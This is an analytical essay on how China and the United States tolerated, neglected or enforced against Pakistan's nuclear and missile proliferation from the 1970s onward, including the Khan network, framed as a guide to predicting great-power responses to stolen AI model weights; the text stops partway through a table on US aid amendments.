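# How great powers have tolerated their partners' weapons proliferation, and what this predicts about stolen AI

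## Patrons, clients and what it means to tolerate proliferation

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to states that lack them. In the central case, the technology changed hands several times. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) recounts that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment consortium Urenco, left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 supplier companies. In the early 1980s Khan also obtained the design of a bomb that China had tested in 1966. His network then sold Pakistan's enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also got a bomb design, reportedly the Chinese one.

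China and the United States both had influence over Pakistan during these years, and each acted late, partially or not at all. This nuclear record may help predict whether China, Russia or the United States would step in if one of its partners stole the weights of an advanced AI model. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it on suitable computers.

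### Enrichment, centrifuges and a bomb that works

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by roughly 1%.

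A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Operators convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and feed it into a tall cylinder that turns in a vacuum, in some designs at more than 50,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A scoop draws off the richer gas and sends it to the next machine, while the poorer gas goes back a stage. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them into a cascade. By the time the uranium is 20% uranium-235, the plant has done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%.

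How a centrifuge works is no secret, but it is hard to build a rotor balanced well enough to survive those speeds, get it quickly past the frequencies at which it shakes itself apart, and repeat this thousands of times. Khan's later model, the P-2, had around 100 parts, so the 10,000 machines that Libya ordered would have needed about a million parts. The supplier contacts therefore mattered as much as the blueprints. Pakistan began buying components from Urenco's European suppliers in August 1975, before Khan left the Netherlands, and first enriched uranium in April 1978.

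A state that has bomb fuel still needs a working weapon design. In an implosion weapon, explosives must squeeze the core evenly and very fast, before the energy the core releases blows it apart. A state working alone would normally want a test explosion to be confident of its design, and other governments can detect a test. A design that has already worked spares the recipient much of the design work and testing. The Chinese design was also attractive because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, China had developed it as a compact bomb for a missile.

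### What the rules restrict

The central legal barrier is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. These states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or in any way help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them (Congressional Research Service, *China*, 2026). All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that can detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can report a problem but have no power to shut a plant.

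India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors there see only the facilities those governments have agreed to open. China joined only in March 1992, so its help to Pakistan's bomb programme in the 1980s did not violate the treaty.

Two groups of exporting governments cover some of the gaps in the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps control lists of nuclear goods, and its guidelines rule out reactor sales to a state that lacks safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. China joined in 2004 but has kept building reactors in Pakistan. The United States accepts only the first two, whose contracts predate China's membership. The Missile Technology Control Regime, set up in 1987, restricts exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Its guidelines are voluntary. China is not a member but has said that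 it will follow them.

Fitzpatrick (2007) pointed out in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* that such procurement is often not explicitly illegal and relies on loopholes in export controls. Whether a government broke a rule is therefore a separate question from whether it allowed proliferation, and only the second helps much in predicting how it would treat a technology that no treaty yet covers.

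### Five kinds of conduct

A patron here is a great power that gives a weaker state, its client, protection, arms, money or trade that the client could not easily replace. Clients depend on their patrons but don't have to obey them, and a patron may want something from a client badly enough to tolerate much that it dislikes. The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the term "sheltered pursuit" for building nuclear weapons while a major power shields the builder from being stopped.

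A patron can behave in five ways towards proliferation by a client, or by its own companies on a client's behalf.

| Conduct | Does the patron know? | Could it act? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Yes | Yes | Supplies the technology, material or design itself |
| Tolerance | Yes | Yes | Leaves its means unused |
| Neglect | No, or only vaguely | Yes, or it could soon learn to | Does not look, or never builds the capacity |
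| Inability | Perhaps | No | Tries and fails, or has nothing that would work |
| Enforcement | Yes | Yes | Uses its means against the client or the supplier |

One government can fit several rows at once. China might sponsor one programme, ignore one private broker and arrest another in the same year, so "China's policy on proliferation" is usually too broad to classify.

The closest developed scheme comes from the study of terrorism. *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman 2005) defines passive support as knowingly letting others in the country aid a terrorist group when the government can stop them or has chosen not to develop the capacity to do so. The definition excludes governments that are unaware of the aid or that try to stop it and fail. A longer list by Byman, reproduced in Middle East Quarterly, distinguishes "passive supporters", who turn a blind eye, from "unwilling hosts", who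 are too weak to act.

Byman's definition covers both governments that never built the capacity to act and governments that have it but don't use it. The table separates them because training and equipment may help the first kind but won't change the mind of a government that has decided not to act. The two can be hard to tell apart, as Byman's Saudi case shows. Before September 2001, Saudi Arabia had no system of financial regulation and did not oversee its charities, so it could truthfully say that it was unable to trace money going to al-Qaeda. But the monarchy had made few efforts to fill these gaps, which were long known. After al-Qaeda attacked inside the kingdom in 2003, it tightened rules on charities and money transfers and greatly expanded its ability to fight terrorism. When a government develops a capacity soon after it starts to want it, its earlier incapacity looks much like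 a choice.

The analogy is limited because the governments Byman studied were dealing with people on their own soil, whom they could arrest. A patron has that kind of authority over its own exporters, but only leverage over a client. It can threaten to withhold aid, for example, but the client may defy the threat, expecting the patron not to carry it out.

### Three tests for tolerance

Calling a patron's conduct tolerance requires showing that the patron knew of the proliferation, had usable means to oppose it, and chose not to use them.

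A means is "usable" if it had a fair chance of working, even if using it would have required a large sacrifice. A patron may be right to keep arming an ally in the middle of a war, but it has still chosen to tolerate the ally's proliferation. The sacrifice it avoided explains that choice and may excuse it. If the need for a large sacrifice counted as inability, no patron would ever have tolerated anything, because there is always something it would rather not lose.

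These tests help to analyse an argument that Vann Van Diepen, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, made to Politico in 2017. Chinese companies and individuals had by then supplied missile programmes in Iran and elsewhere for two decades. Even if the state was not behind the sales, he said, China "hasn't devoted the priority, effort, or resources to thwart" them, and when that goes on for more than 20 years, "over time it becomes a choice".

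One could reply that no large trading state can watch every exporter, and there is decent evidence for this. In *Chasing the Dragon*, a RAND study of China's export controls, Medeiros (2005) judged enforcement by far their weakest part, but could not say how much of the weakness came from lack of will and how much from lack of resources. The commerce ministry had no computerised database of licences or end users. In *From Proliferator to Model Citizen?*, Lieggi (2010) found that the ministry had eight to ten people working on licences, no more than in 2004. She also found signs that enforcement was improving, including a seizure of sensitive goods at the North Korean border. In 2004 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency testified that some Chinese entities had dealt with Pakistani and Iranian weapons programmes without Beijing's knowledge.

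All of this helps explain why exporters whom nobody has noticed go unpunished, but it explains little about Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, who supplied components for Iran's missiles. *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man*, in The Daily Beast, reports that US officials first urged Beijing to act against Lee in about 2006. Beijing did not need to watch every exporter to find him, because it had been given his name. Yet a US indictment alleges that Lee and his associates were still doing business in New York in 2011, and *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak 2023) traces his sales up to at least 2014. By 2023 there were rumours that Lee was in prison, but his network was still active. Lee's was not the only such case. Washington raised a number of missile-related cases with Beijing in 2022, and the State Department reported the next year that most remained unresolved.

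China's claim that it lacks the capacity to control its exports has also become harder to believe. In 2025 it introduced rare-earth export licences that require real-time reporting and declarations of end use, a system that Defense One (2025) noted takes considerable bureaucratic capacity. Sanderson (2026) describes the aim as full control and visibility over production and exports of certain rare earths. Rare-earth processing is a concentrated industry, so it is easier to follow than every trader in gauges and aluminium alloy, and China's capacity in 2025 doesn't prove that it had the same capacity in 2005. Still, the licences show how far the state can go when it cares about where a product ends up. Meanwhile, the flow to Iran continues. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on Iranian customs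 data, of about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use parts to Iran's defence ministry in the first half of 2026. If the Chinese paperwork also named the ministry, China can hardly plead ignorance, though that plea would be more plausible if the forms named a front company.

Van Diepen's remark therefore holds in a narrower form. Beijing's handling of Lee and other dealers whom Washington named meets all three tests for tolerance. For the rest, 20 years of thin staffing is neglect, which becomes tolerance only in cases where Beijing is warned and does nothing.

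The U.S. House of Representatives' *The China-Iran Nuclear Pipeline* (2015) includes the argument that the supposedly private brokers were probably proxies of the Chinese government. If so, China was covertly sponsoring proliferation, not just tolerating it. Official US findings do not go that far. The US government has concluded that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in such transfers, and Lincy (2021) told a congressional commission that Chinese state firms no longer export fissile material, or equipment to produce it, without international safeguards, as they did in earlier decades.

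### Why knowledge is the hardest thing to prove

The evidence that a patron had usable means is mostly public. Aid budgets, trade figures, export laws and past arrests show what it could have done. It is harder to show that the patron chose not to act, because inaction leaves few records unless one person wrote down an option and another refused it. Inaction can also look innocent. US intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so that they could keep watching him. Outsiders can't distinguish waiting to learn more from waiting to avoid acting until they see what the government does later.

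Knowledge is harder still to establish, because we have to show what a patron knew and when. In 1979, The Washington Post named Khan as the engineer who had probably taken the Dutch blueprints (Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*), so no Western government could later claim that it had never heard of Pakistan's purchases. But in the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice the components Pakistan needed so that he could sell the surplus. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change, so their knowledge of his purchases doesn't show that they knew about his sales.

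Secrecy also protects both the accused state and its accuser. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state-owned company sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, a component of its centrifuges, for about $70,000. Washington knew of the sale from a National Security Agency intercept, according to an account published by the Hoover Institution. The public knew only because a newspaper obtained the story in February 1996. US law required sanctions if China had "willfully" exported such technology. Secretary of State Warren Christopher concluded that there was no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew of the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. Chinese officials would neither confirm nor deny the sale, and said any such deal would have been too routine to interest their superiors.

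They may have been right, since $70,000 is a small order. But it was widely known that the administration did not want to impose sanctions, because it feared China would retaliate against American business. In an earlier dispute over missiles for Pakistan, the State Department found no proof that the shipment contained missiles and so avoided the toughest penalties, according to a press report in the U.S. Senate's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996). An official finding that a patron did not know about a transfer is weak evidence when the opposite finding would harm the interests of the government making it.

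The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) offers a sensible approach to this problem. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Britain alleged that Albania had colluded in laying them, but the court rejected this for lack of proof, since so grave a charge needed a high degree of certainty. It also held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew of the mines. But because a state's control of its territory can prevent a victim from getting direct proof, the court allowed more room for inference from consistent facts. Albania had watched that coast closely. The minelayers must have spent at least two hours there, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. Afterwards Albania protested about the British navy but did not object to the minelaying or open an investigation. The court held Albania responsible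 by 11 votes to 5.

The same reasoning applies to patrons. Accusing a patron of sponsoring a transfer is more serious than accusing it of knowing about one, and needs stronger proof. To judge whether a patron knew, we can reasonably ask how closely it watches comparable trade, how visible the transfer was, and whether it reacted as if unpleasantly surprised. Such inferences are much harder to draw about China's customs territory than about a strait watched from the heights.

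### The main events, 1974 to 2004

Most of these dates come from Laufer, and several of the transfers remain matters of suspicion.

- **1974:** India tests a nuclear device in May. In September Khan writes to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help.
- **1975:** Khan leaves the Netherlands with the centrifuge blueprints.
- **1978:** Pakistan enriches uranium for the first time, at Kahuta.
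- **1979:** The United States cuts off aid to Pakistan in April over the Kahuta plant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December makes Pakistan too useful to punish.
- **Early 1980s:** Khan acquires the Chinese bomb design.
- **Mid-1980s:** Pakistan has enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Khan reportedly starts buying for export.
- **1989:** Iran is thought to receive its first centrifuge parts around this time.
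- **1992:** China joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan begins missile cooperation with North Korea.
- **1996:** After the dispute over ring magnets, China pledges not to assist nuclear facilities that lack safeguards.
- **1997:** Khan begins shipping centrifuges to Libya and, it is suspected, to North Korea.
- **1998:** India and then Pakistan carry out nuclear tests in May.
- **2001:** Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, forces Khan into retirement.
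- **2003:** In October the authorities intercept the cargo ship BBC China on its way to Libya with parts for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya renounces its weapons programme in December.
- **2004:** Khan confesses on Pakistani television on 4 February, and Musharraf soon issues a pardon.

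## China as supplier of Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes

China almost certainly gave Pakistan a tested weapon design, and Khan wrote that it also gave enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. China has always denied helping any country to get the bomb. The best evidence that it helped Pakistan is in US diplomatic and intelligence papers, many of which the National Security Archive (2004), a private research institute in Washington, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) published the first CIA records on the subject, with long passages blacked out. *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes* (Smith and Warrick, 2009) made Khan's own account public. The Congressional Research Service has also collected decades of press reports, mostly based on leaked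 intelligence.

### What China supplied

| Item | Date and quantity | US government findings | Khan, the press and others | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Early 1980s | Intelligence estimate of January 1983: China may have supplied a "fairly comprehensive package" | Khan: a blueprint came with the uranium | Strong |
| Highly enriched uranium | 1982, about 50 kg | Officials told The Washington Post that they had known for decades | Khan: a Pakistani aircraft collected it from Urumqi | Good for the transfer, but the amount is Khan's |
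| Help with making bomb fuel | By 1983 | State Department, June 1983: cooperation "has taken place" | Khan: 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride | Good for the help, but the amount is Khan's |
| M-11 missiles | November 1992, 34 missiles | Formal finding in November 2000 that Chinese entities had transferred missiles | A former CIA official gave the number in 1998 | Strong |
| Ring magnets | Late 1994 to mid-1995, 5,000 | State Department, January 1997: "a large number" | Newspapers gave the number and price | Strong |
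| Missile factory | From 1995 | Pentagon, 1997: Pakistan has such a plant | Leaked estimate: Chinese blueprints and equipment | Strong for the plant, fair for China's part |
| Furnace and diagnostic equipment | 1996 | State Department would not say whether the transfer took place | Leaked CIA report | Fair for the sale, weak for delivery |

The evidence that China transferred the weapon design is strong because two independent accounts are consistent. In the January 1983 estimate, analysts said they believed that China gave "verbal consent" in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a nuclear explosive, and a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology. In Khan's account, as told in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), Mao Zedong and Bhutto set the terms at a meeting in 1976. Khan wrote years before the CIA released its estimate, so he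 can't have taken the date from it. Chinese-language papers were also among the bomb documents that Libya surrendered. The design is usually called CHIC-4, but that name is less well documented than the transfer. A reader's comment under *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017) attributes the name to Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier.

The evidence that China supplied the uranium depends more heavily on Khan. He wrote that a Chinese minister had "gifted" it to Pakistan at Khan's "personal request", according to the Deccan Herald. Khan was writing for Pakistani intelligence after he was detained in January 2004 for unauthorised nuclear sales, so he had reason to exaggerate his services to the state. But US officials told Smith and Warrick that they had long known of the transfer and had once confronted China about it privately. China denied it, and Washington neither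 raised the matter publicly nor imposed direct sanctions. Pakistan also rejected the story, according to a headline in the CPC Outreach Journal, a US Air Force news digest. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said in Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts* that he knew of no other nuclear-weapon state that had given a non-nuclear country highly enriched uranium for military use.

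The 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride contained roughly ten tons of uranium. If it was natural uranium, a working centrifuge plant could have turned it into about another 50 kg of weapons-grade material. Even so, China's help did not quickly give Pakistan a usable arsenal. Burr notes that Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987 and had none that a fighter aircraft could really deliver until 1995.

Pakistan also supplied technology to China. When Khan went to Beijing for Mao's funeral in September 1976, he briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the enrichment technology he had taken from the Netherlands. Pakistan later helped China build an enrichment plant at Hanzhong. (Unredacted calls the technology gaseous diffusion, but Khan had stolen designs for centrifuges, which use a different process.) The Wisconsin Project's *A New China Syndrome* reports that observers saw Chinese scientists at Kahuta,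 helping Pakistan to enrich uranium. Since Khan was offering China enrichment technology, some of them may have been there to learn about it.

Several other claims are less certain. West German officials said that in 1986 China sold Pakistan tritium, a hydrogen isotope that boosts a bomb's yield. Two former US bomb designers have said that China tested Pakistan's first bomb for it in 1990. Paul's *Chinese-Pakistani nuclear/missile ties and balance of power politics* (2003) states as fact that China helped build the Khushab reactor, which makes plutonium and has no safeguards, but the Congressional Research Service describes this only as a suspicion. It also notes that Clinton administration officials denied that China had supplied Khushab's heavy-water plant but said they did not know who had. A New York Times editorial said in 2011 that China was helping with a new reactor at Khushab. Arms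 Control Wonk's *Chinese Help on Khushab-4?* (2011) questioned this, noting that China's known plans were for power reactors at another site, Chashma.

The missiles are a clearer case, although Washington took eight years to reach a decision on them. The M-11 just reaches the payload and range at which the Missile Technology Control Regime applies. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, testified in 1998 that China delivered 34 of them to Pakistan in November 1992. They reportedly stayed in crates at Sargodha air base, which gave officials who wanted to avoid sanctions a reason to keep doubting the evidence. US intelligence agencies publicly confirmed the missiles in September 1999. Days later the State Department replied that it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet decided whether sanctions were due. It reportedly made a decision in 2000 only because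 Senator Jesse Helms would not let the Senate confirm a State Department nominee until it did.

### Why China did it

China's first motive was its rivalry with India. It became Pakistan's main arms supplier after the United States stopped selling weapons to both India and Pakistan over their 1965 war, and it agreed to help Pakistan build a bomb in the same year as India's first nuclear test. Paul argues that Beijing wanted India tied down in South Asia and treated as the equal of Pakistan, a smaller country, so that it could not rival China across Asia. He expected the policy to backfire. In his account, Pakistan's progress with Chinese aid led Rajiv Gandhi to start an Indian weapons programme in about 1988, and India cited China's nuclear ties with Pakistan when it tested in 1998.

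There is also good evidence that China sold nuclear materials for money, but most of it concerns sales to countries other than Pakistan. In late 1979, China's State Council was short of funds for modernisation and told its ministries to start selling surpluses. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence concluded in 1983 that China had since exported nuclear materials without safeguards "mainly to earn hard currency". Washington suspected sales of uranium and heavy water to Argentina and South Africa. The Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* reports that China even shipped sensitive nuclear material to India in the summer of 1984. A wish to contain India would not explain that shipment, but the ministries' orders to sell would.

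Hard currency is a much weaker explanation for China's help to Pakistan. China made its first commitments in 1974 and 1976, years before the export drive, and if Khan is right, the uranium was a gift. The analysts of 1983 thought Pakistan might be a special case, based on an alliance dating from 1963. Centrifuge technology is a more plausible return for China's help, because China's own enrichment work was lagging and it could not easily buy the technology elsewhere. It is unclear how far Beijing regarded the arrangement as a trade, because the relevant passages of the estimate remain secret.

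China's view of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it one less reason to withhold help from Pakistan. China saw the treaty as another unequal one, which let the great powers keep their weapons and denied other countries the means to defend themselves. As late as November 1992, after China had joined, some Chinese participants at an arms control conference argued that if nuclear weapons had kept the peace between Moscow and Washington, rivals such as India and Pakistan deserved "the same chance", though this was by then a minority view. But a belief that every state has a right to the bomb would not explain why China gave Pakistan in particular so much help.

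### Kroenig's theory of nuclear suppliers

In *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2010) tries to explain such transfers in general. He studies "sensitive nuclear assistance", which the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* defines as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities to produce it. Kroenig starts from the idea that a new nuclear power is a bigger problem for some states than for others. A state strong enough to invade the new nuclear power loses that option, its threats become less believable, and regional crises may drag it in. It may also lose influence over allies who no longer need its protection. A state that could never have invaded loses little, and it gains if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

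Kroenig derives three predictions from this. A state is more likely to give sensitive assistance if it is weak relative to the recipient, if the two share an enemy, and if it does not depend on a superpower for its security. The last condition matters because superpowers have interests everywhere, so they oppose proliferation everywhere and can press the states they protect to do the same.

China's help to Pakistan plainly fits the prediction about a common enemy. It also fits the one about dependence, because China did not rely on an American security guarantee. The fit with the prediction about relative weakness is more doubtful. China was much stronger than Pakistan, and the two share a border, though it runs through some of the world's highest mountains. China arguably could not have fought a land war in Pakistan in 1982, but it also had no wish to, and a friendly power that never expects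 to invade its neighbour loses little by arming it, however strong that power is. Kroenig's theory is based on what a supplier could do to the recipient, but in this case what China wanted to do seems at least as important.

His article in the American Political Science Review found that suppliers' strategic circumstances had the most influence on whether they gave sensitive assistance. This is consistent with the CIA's finding about hard currency because the two concern different goods. China sold ordinary nuclear materials to several buyers for cash, and it gave a bomb design to Pakistan, its ally against India.

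Leon Sigal, reviewing *Exporting the Bomb* in Pacific Affairs, made a more serious objection, that there are very few cases and Kroenig's definition leaves even fewer. It excludes power reactors and dual-use equipment (goods with both civilian and military uses), so ring magnets, furnaces and missiles fall outside the theory. These made up most of what the United States and China argued about in the 1990s. Sigal also thought that Kroenig exaggerated how fiercely powerful states oppose proliferation, and cited US policy towards Pakistan during the Afghan war as one example. Kroenig's account explains the transfers of the early 1980s well, but it explains little of what came later.

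### What Washington offered for China's promises

US officials raised Pakistan's programme with China from at least 1981, when the briefing paper for Secretary of State Alexander Haig's talks with Deng Xiaoping warned of the damage a Pakistani test would do. In December 1982 the US ambassador, Arthur Hummel, cabled that Chinese officials had privately denied helping any country to develop nuclear weapons, but would not give "an unequivocal answer" when asked specifically about Pakistan.

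The embassy sent a second cable the next day. China planned a large nuclear power industry, American firms such as Westinghouse were competing for contracts worth billions of dollars, and the embassy thought closer cooperation would lead China to tighten its export policy. Reactor technology was Washington's main inducement for the next 15 years. It was a flawed one because American companies wanted the sales as much as China wanted the reactors, and they lost business each year without a deal.

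China announced in September 1983 that it would join the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a December 1985 memorandum, the CIA attributed this decision partly to a wish for American nuclear technology. In January 1984, Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a White House toast that China did not engage in proliferation or help other countries develop nuclear weapons. The two governments had arranged the statement beforehand. Assistant Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote that it would "resolve the concern which arose from past Chinese assistance to Pakistan", so he evidently accepted that the assistance had taken place. Someone at the State Department noted in the margin of a cable that Zhao's statement did not cover the future. Chinese officials later said in private that it did, but never put this in writing.

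China was still making unsafeguarded nuclear deliveries in 1984. The CIA thought these fulfilled contracts signed before China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it knew of no such deliveries in 1985. The United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that July. Congress was unconvinced and barred reactor sales to China until a president certified that it was not helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, no president could certify this for 12 years.

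Washington relied more on sanctions when it came to missiles. The Congressional Research Service traces the sequence:

- **June 1991:** The United States restricts exports of satellites, supercomputers and missile technology over M-11 technology sent to Pakistan.
- **March 1992:** It lifts the sanctions, after China has tentatively promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime.
- **November 1992:** China delivers the 34 complete missiles, by Oehler's account.
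- **August 1993:** Washington imposes new sanctions, but only for missile equipment.
- **October 1994:** China promises not to export missiles of this class, and Washington lifts the sanctions the following month.

The nuclear dispute also continued after China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. That January, US diplomats had asked China not to sell Pakistan a power reactor unless Pakistan accepted inspections at all its nuclear sites. Wu Chengjiang of the Chinese Foreign Ministry answered that inspections at the new reactor were enough and, correctly, that the treaty required no more. More troublingly, a State Department briefing paper from about December 1992 still referred to China's "continuing activities with Pakistan's nuclear weapons program".

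The sharpest confrontation was over the ring magnets, which a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation had sold to Pakistan. In February 1996 Christopher had the US Export-Import Bank suspend financing for deals in China for a month. CIA director John Deutch thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. The Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative objected that there was no solid proof. Boeing and Westinghouse both stood to lose from broad sanctions, and Westinghouse had deals pending with the China National Nuclear Corporation. The United States dropped the threat of sanctions in May, when China publicly pledged not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards.

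Within months, the press reported a CIA finding that the same subsidiary had sold a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment to unsafeguarded facilities in Pakistan. The CIA thought the deal had probably needed "senior-level government approval", and that Chinese officials planned to falsify the paperwork. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken its promise.

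China had stronger reasons to cooperate in 1997, as President Jiang Zemin prepared for a summit in Washington. It issued nuclear export regulations in September and promised in October not to start new nuclear projects in Iran. President Clinton agreed to put the 1985 agreement into effect, a decision the reactor industry had lobbied hard for, and signed the certifications in January 1998. The administration made a carefully limited claim to Congress that it had "no direct evidence" of transfers to Pakistan's unsafeguarded programme since the May 1996 pledge. In January, however, US officials also learned that a Chinese company was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used to make uranium hexafluoride. Washington protested and Beijing reportedly stopped the sale.

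The missile dispute ended in a similar bargain. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and to publish export controls. Washington formally found that sanctions were due for the M-11s and waived them at the same time. It also resumed licensing satellite exports and agreed to discuss extending a deal on Chinese launches. The Washington Times reported that a Chinese company made 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan in the first months of 2001. That September the United States sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and again blocked satellite exports. China published the promised missile export controls in August 2002, two months before another summit.

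### Why the state's own transfers declined

Official US findings agree that China greatly reduced its nuclear and missile transfers during the 1990s. One reading is that pressure and inducements worked. China made promises when it wanted something from Washington, and these grew more specific, from Zhao's vague toast to published control lists. The evidence that China gave away bomb fuel, weapon designs or complete M-11s after the early 1990s is not as good as the evidence for earlier transfers.

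Pakistan is a poor test of this reading, though. Paul suggests that China's nuclear transfers fell because Pakistan no longer needed much help. By the late 1990s Pakistan had a weapon design, its own enrichment plant and a missile factory, so China gave up little by promising to stop supplying it. Sigal's summary of Kroenig's book offers another explanation, that China became more restrained as its military reach grew.

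Iran is a better test because it still lacked much of what China could provide. China suspended a reactor sale there in 1995 and later cancelled a plant to make uranium hexafluoride near Isfahan. These decisions cost China business and denied Iran real capabilities, at least for a time, although China had already handed over the blueprint for the Isfahan plant. Pressure from Washington probably influenced Beijing, but other factors contributed too. Iran had trouble paying and was turning to Russia for a reactor, and Israel, an important arms supplier to China, had also objected.

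A less flattering reading is that the state withdrew and let companies keep selling. The ring magnet sale might support this, since the National Security Archive thought the central authorities may have lost control of the seller as China's economy grew more complex. Paul argued that this could not explain a long pattern, because a company might break China's commitments unnoticed once or twice but could not keep doing so in such a sensitive field without the government knowing. Sellers in the 1990s were often state-owned, which makes it even harder to separate their conduct from the state's.

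Both readings seem partly right. American pressure persuaded Beijing to stop making the most dangerous transfers itself, because they were easy to trace to Beijing and put valuable technology at risk. The pressure did much less to make Beijing police sales of components, where officials could deny knowledge and Washington had often accepted the denial.

Power reactors are an exception, because the Chinese state never withdrew from supplying them. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it told the other members that it would supply Pakistan with no reactors beyond the first two at Chashma, according to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear security. Chinese companies signed a contract for two more in 2010. Beijing defended the deal by citing a 2003 agreement with Pakistan that predated its membership. The reactors are under safeguards and are not a weapons programme,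 but the deal helps show how China interprets its commitments when an ally wants something.

### The companies since 2000

Washington turned to sanctioning individual sellers. The George W. Bush administration imposed sanctions on Chinese entities 20 times, and the Obama administration did so ten times between 2009 and late 2012. Several firms were sanctioned repeatedly. The penalties were often milder than they looked. When the State Department sanctioned Norinco, a state-owned arms conglomerate, in 2003, the law also called for a ban on importing a range of Chinese government products. The department waived the import ban six times, then permanently in 2007.

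Meanwhile, Chinese firms moved from supplying whole missiles to supplying components, materials and production equipment, which are harder to spot and help the buyer build its own missiles. US intelligence reported that Chinese entities helped Pakistan move towards mass production of solid-fuel missiles in 2003 and were still supplying missile-related items in 2011. By then it described the suppliers as "primarily" private.

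The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 update lists four recent US actions against Chinese suppliers to Pakistan. The State Department sanctioned three entities in October 2023 and three more in April 2024 over parts for ballistic missiles. In September 2024 it sanctioned another for helping Pakistan obtain equipment for testing large rocket motors. In March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to a Chinese company for contributing to Pakistan's "unsafeguarded nuclear activities", which China had promised in 1996 not to assist.

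Iran has since become the bigger concern. The United States sanctioned groups of Chinese suppliers to Iran's missile programme in February, April and May 2025. The targets in April were part of a network buying propellant ingredients for the Revolutionary Guards. In April 2026 the State Department said that entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of missile equipment and technology.

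The State Department complained about Chinese missile transfers in its 2023 yearly report on compliance with arms control agreements, then did not discuss them in the 2024 or 2025 editions. But in another report covering 2023 and 2024, the department found that Chinese firms and individuals were still working to supply weapons programmes in Pakistan, Iran and North Korea.

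## The United States and Pakistan's illegal nuclear purchases, 1979 to 1990

Even with Chinese help, Pakistan had to buy much of its equipment in the West, and its agents sought some of it illegally in the United States. The US government knew this, and US law specified how it should respond. For most of the 1980s, it also gave Pakistan about $600 million a year in aid that it could have withheld. It cut off aid in 1979, restored it after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and did not cut it off again until 1990.

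US decisions about Pakistan's bomb are better documented than any other patron's decisions about a client's bomb. Many of the documents come from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a separate body that advised the president on arms control and lost most of its arguments with State over Pakistan.

### What the three amendments required

After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress began attaching nuclear conditions to foreign aid. Three of these conditions, each named after its sponsor, shaped the debate over Pakistan.

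| Amendment | What triggered it | What it stopped | How a president could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | A country supplied or acquired enrichment technology outside international safeguards | Economic and military aid, export credits | A waiver, which Congress granted for Pakistan in 1981 and again after the first one lapsed in 1987 |
| Solarz (1985) | A government receiving aid, or its agents, illegally exported or tried to export US goods that would significantly help it make a nuclear explosive | Economic and military aid | A waiver, if ending aid would harm the "common defense and security" |
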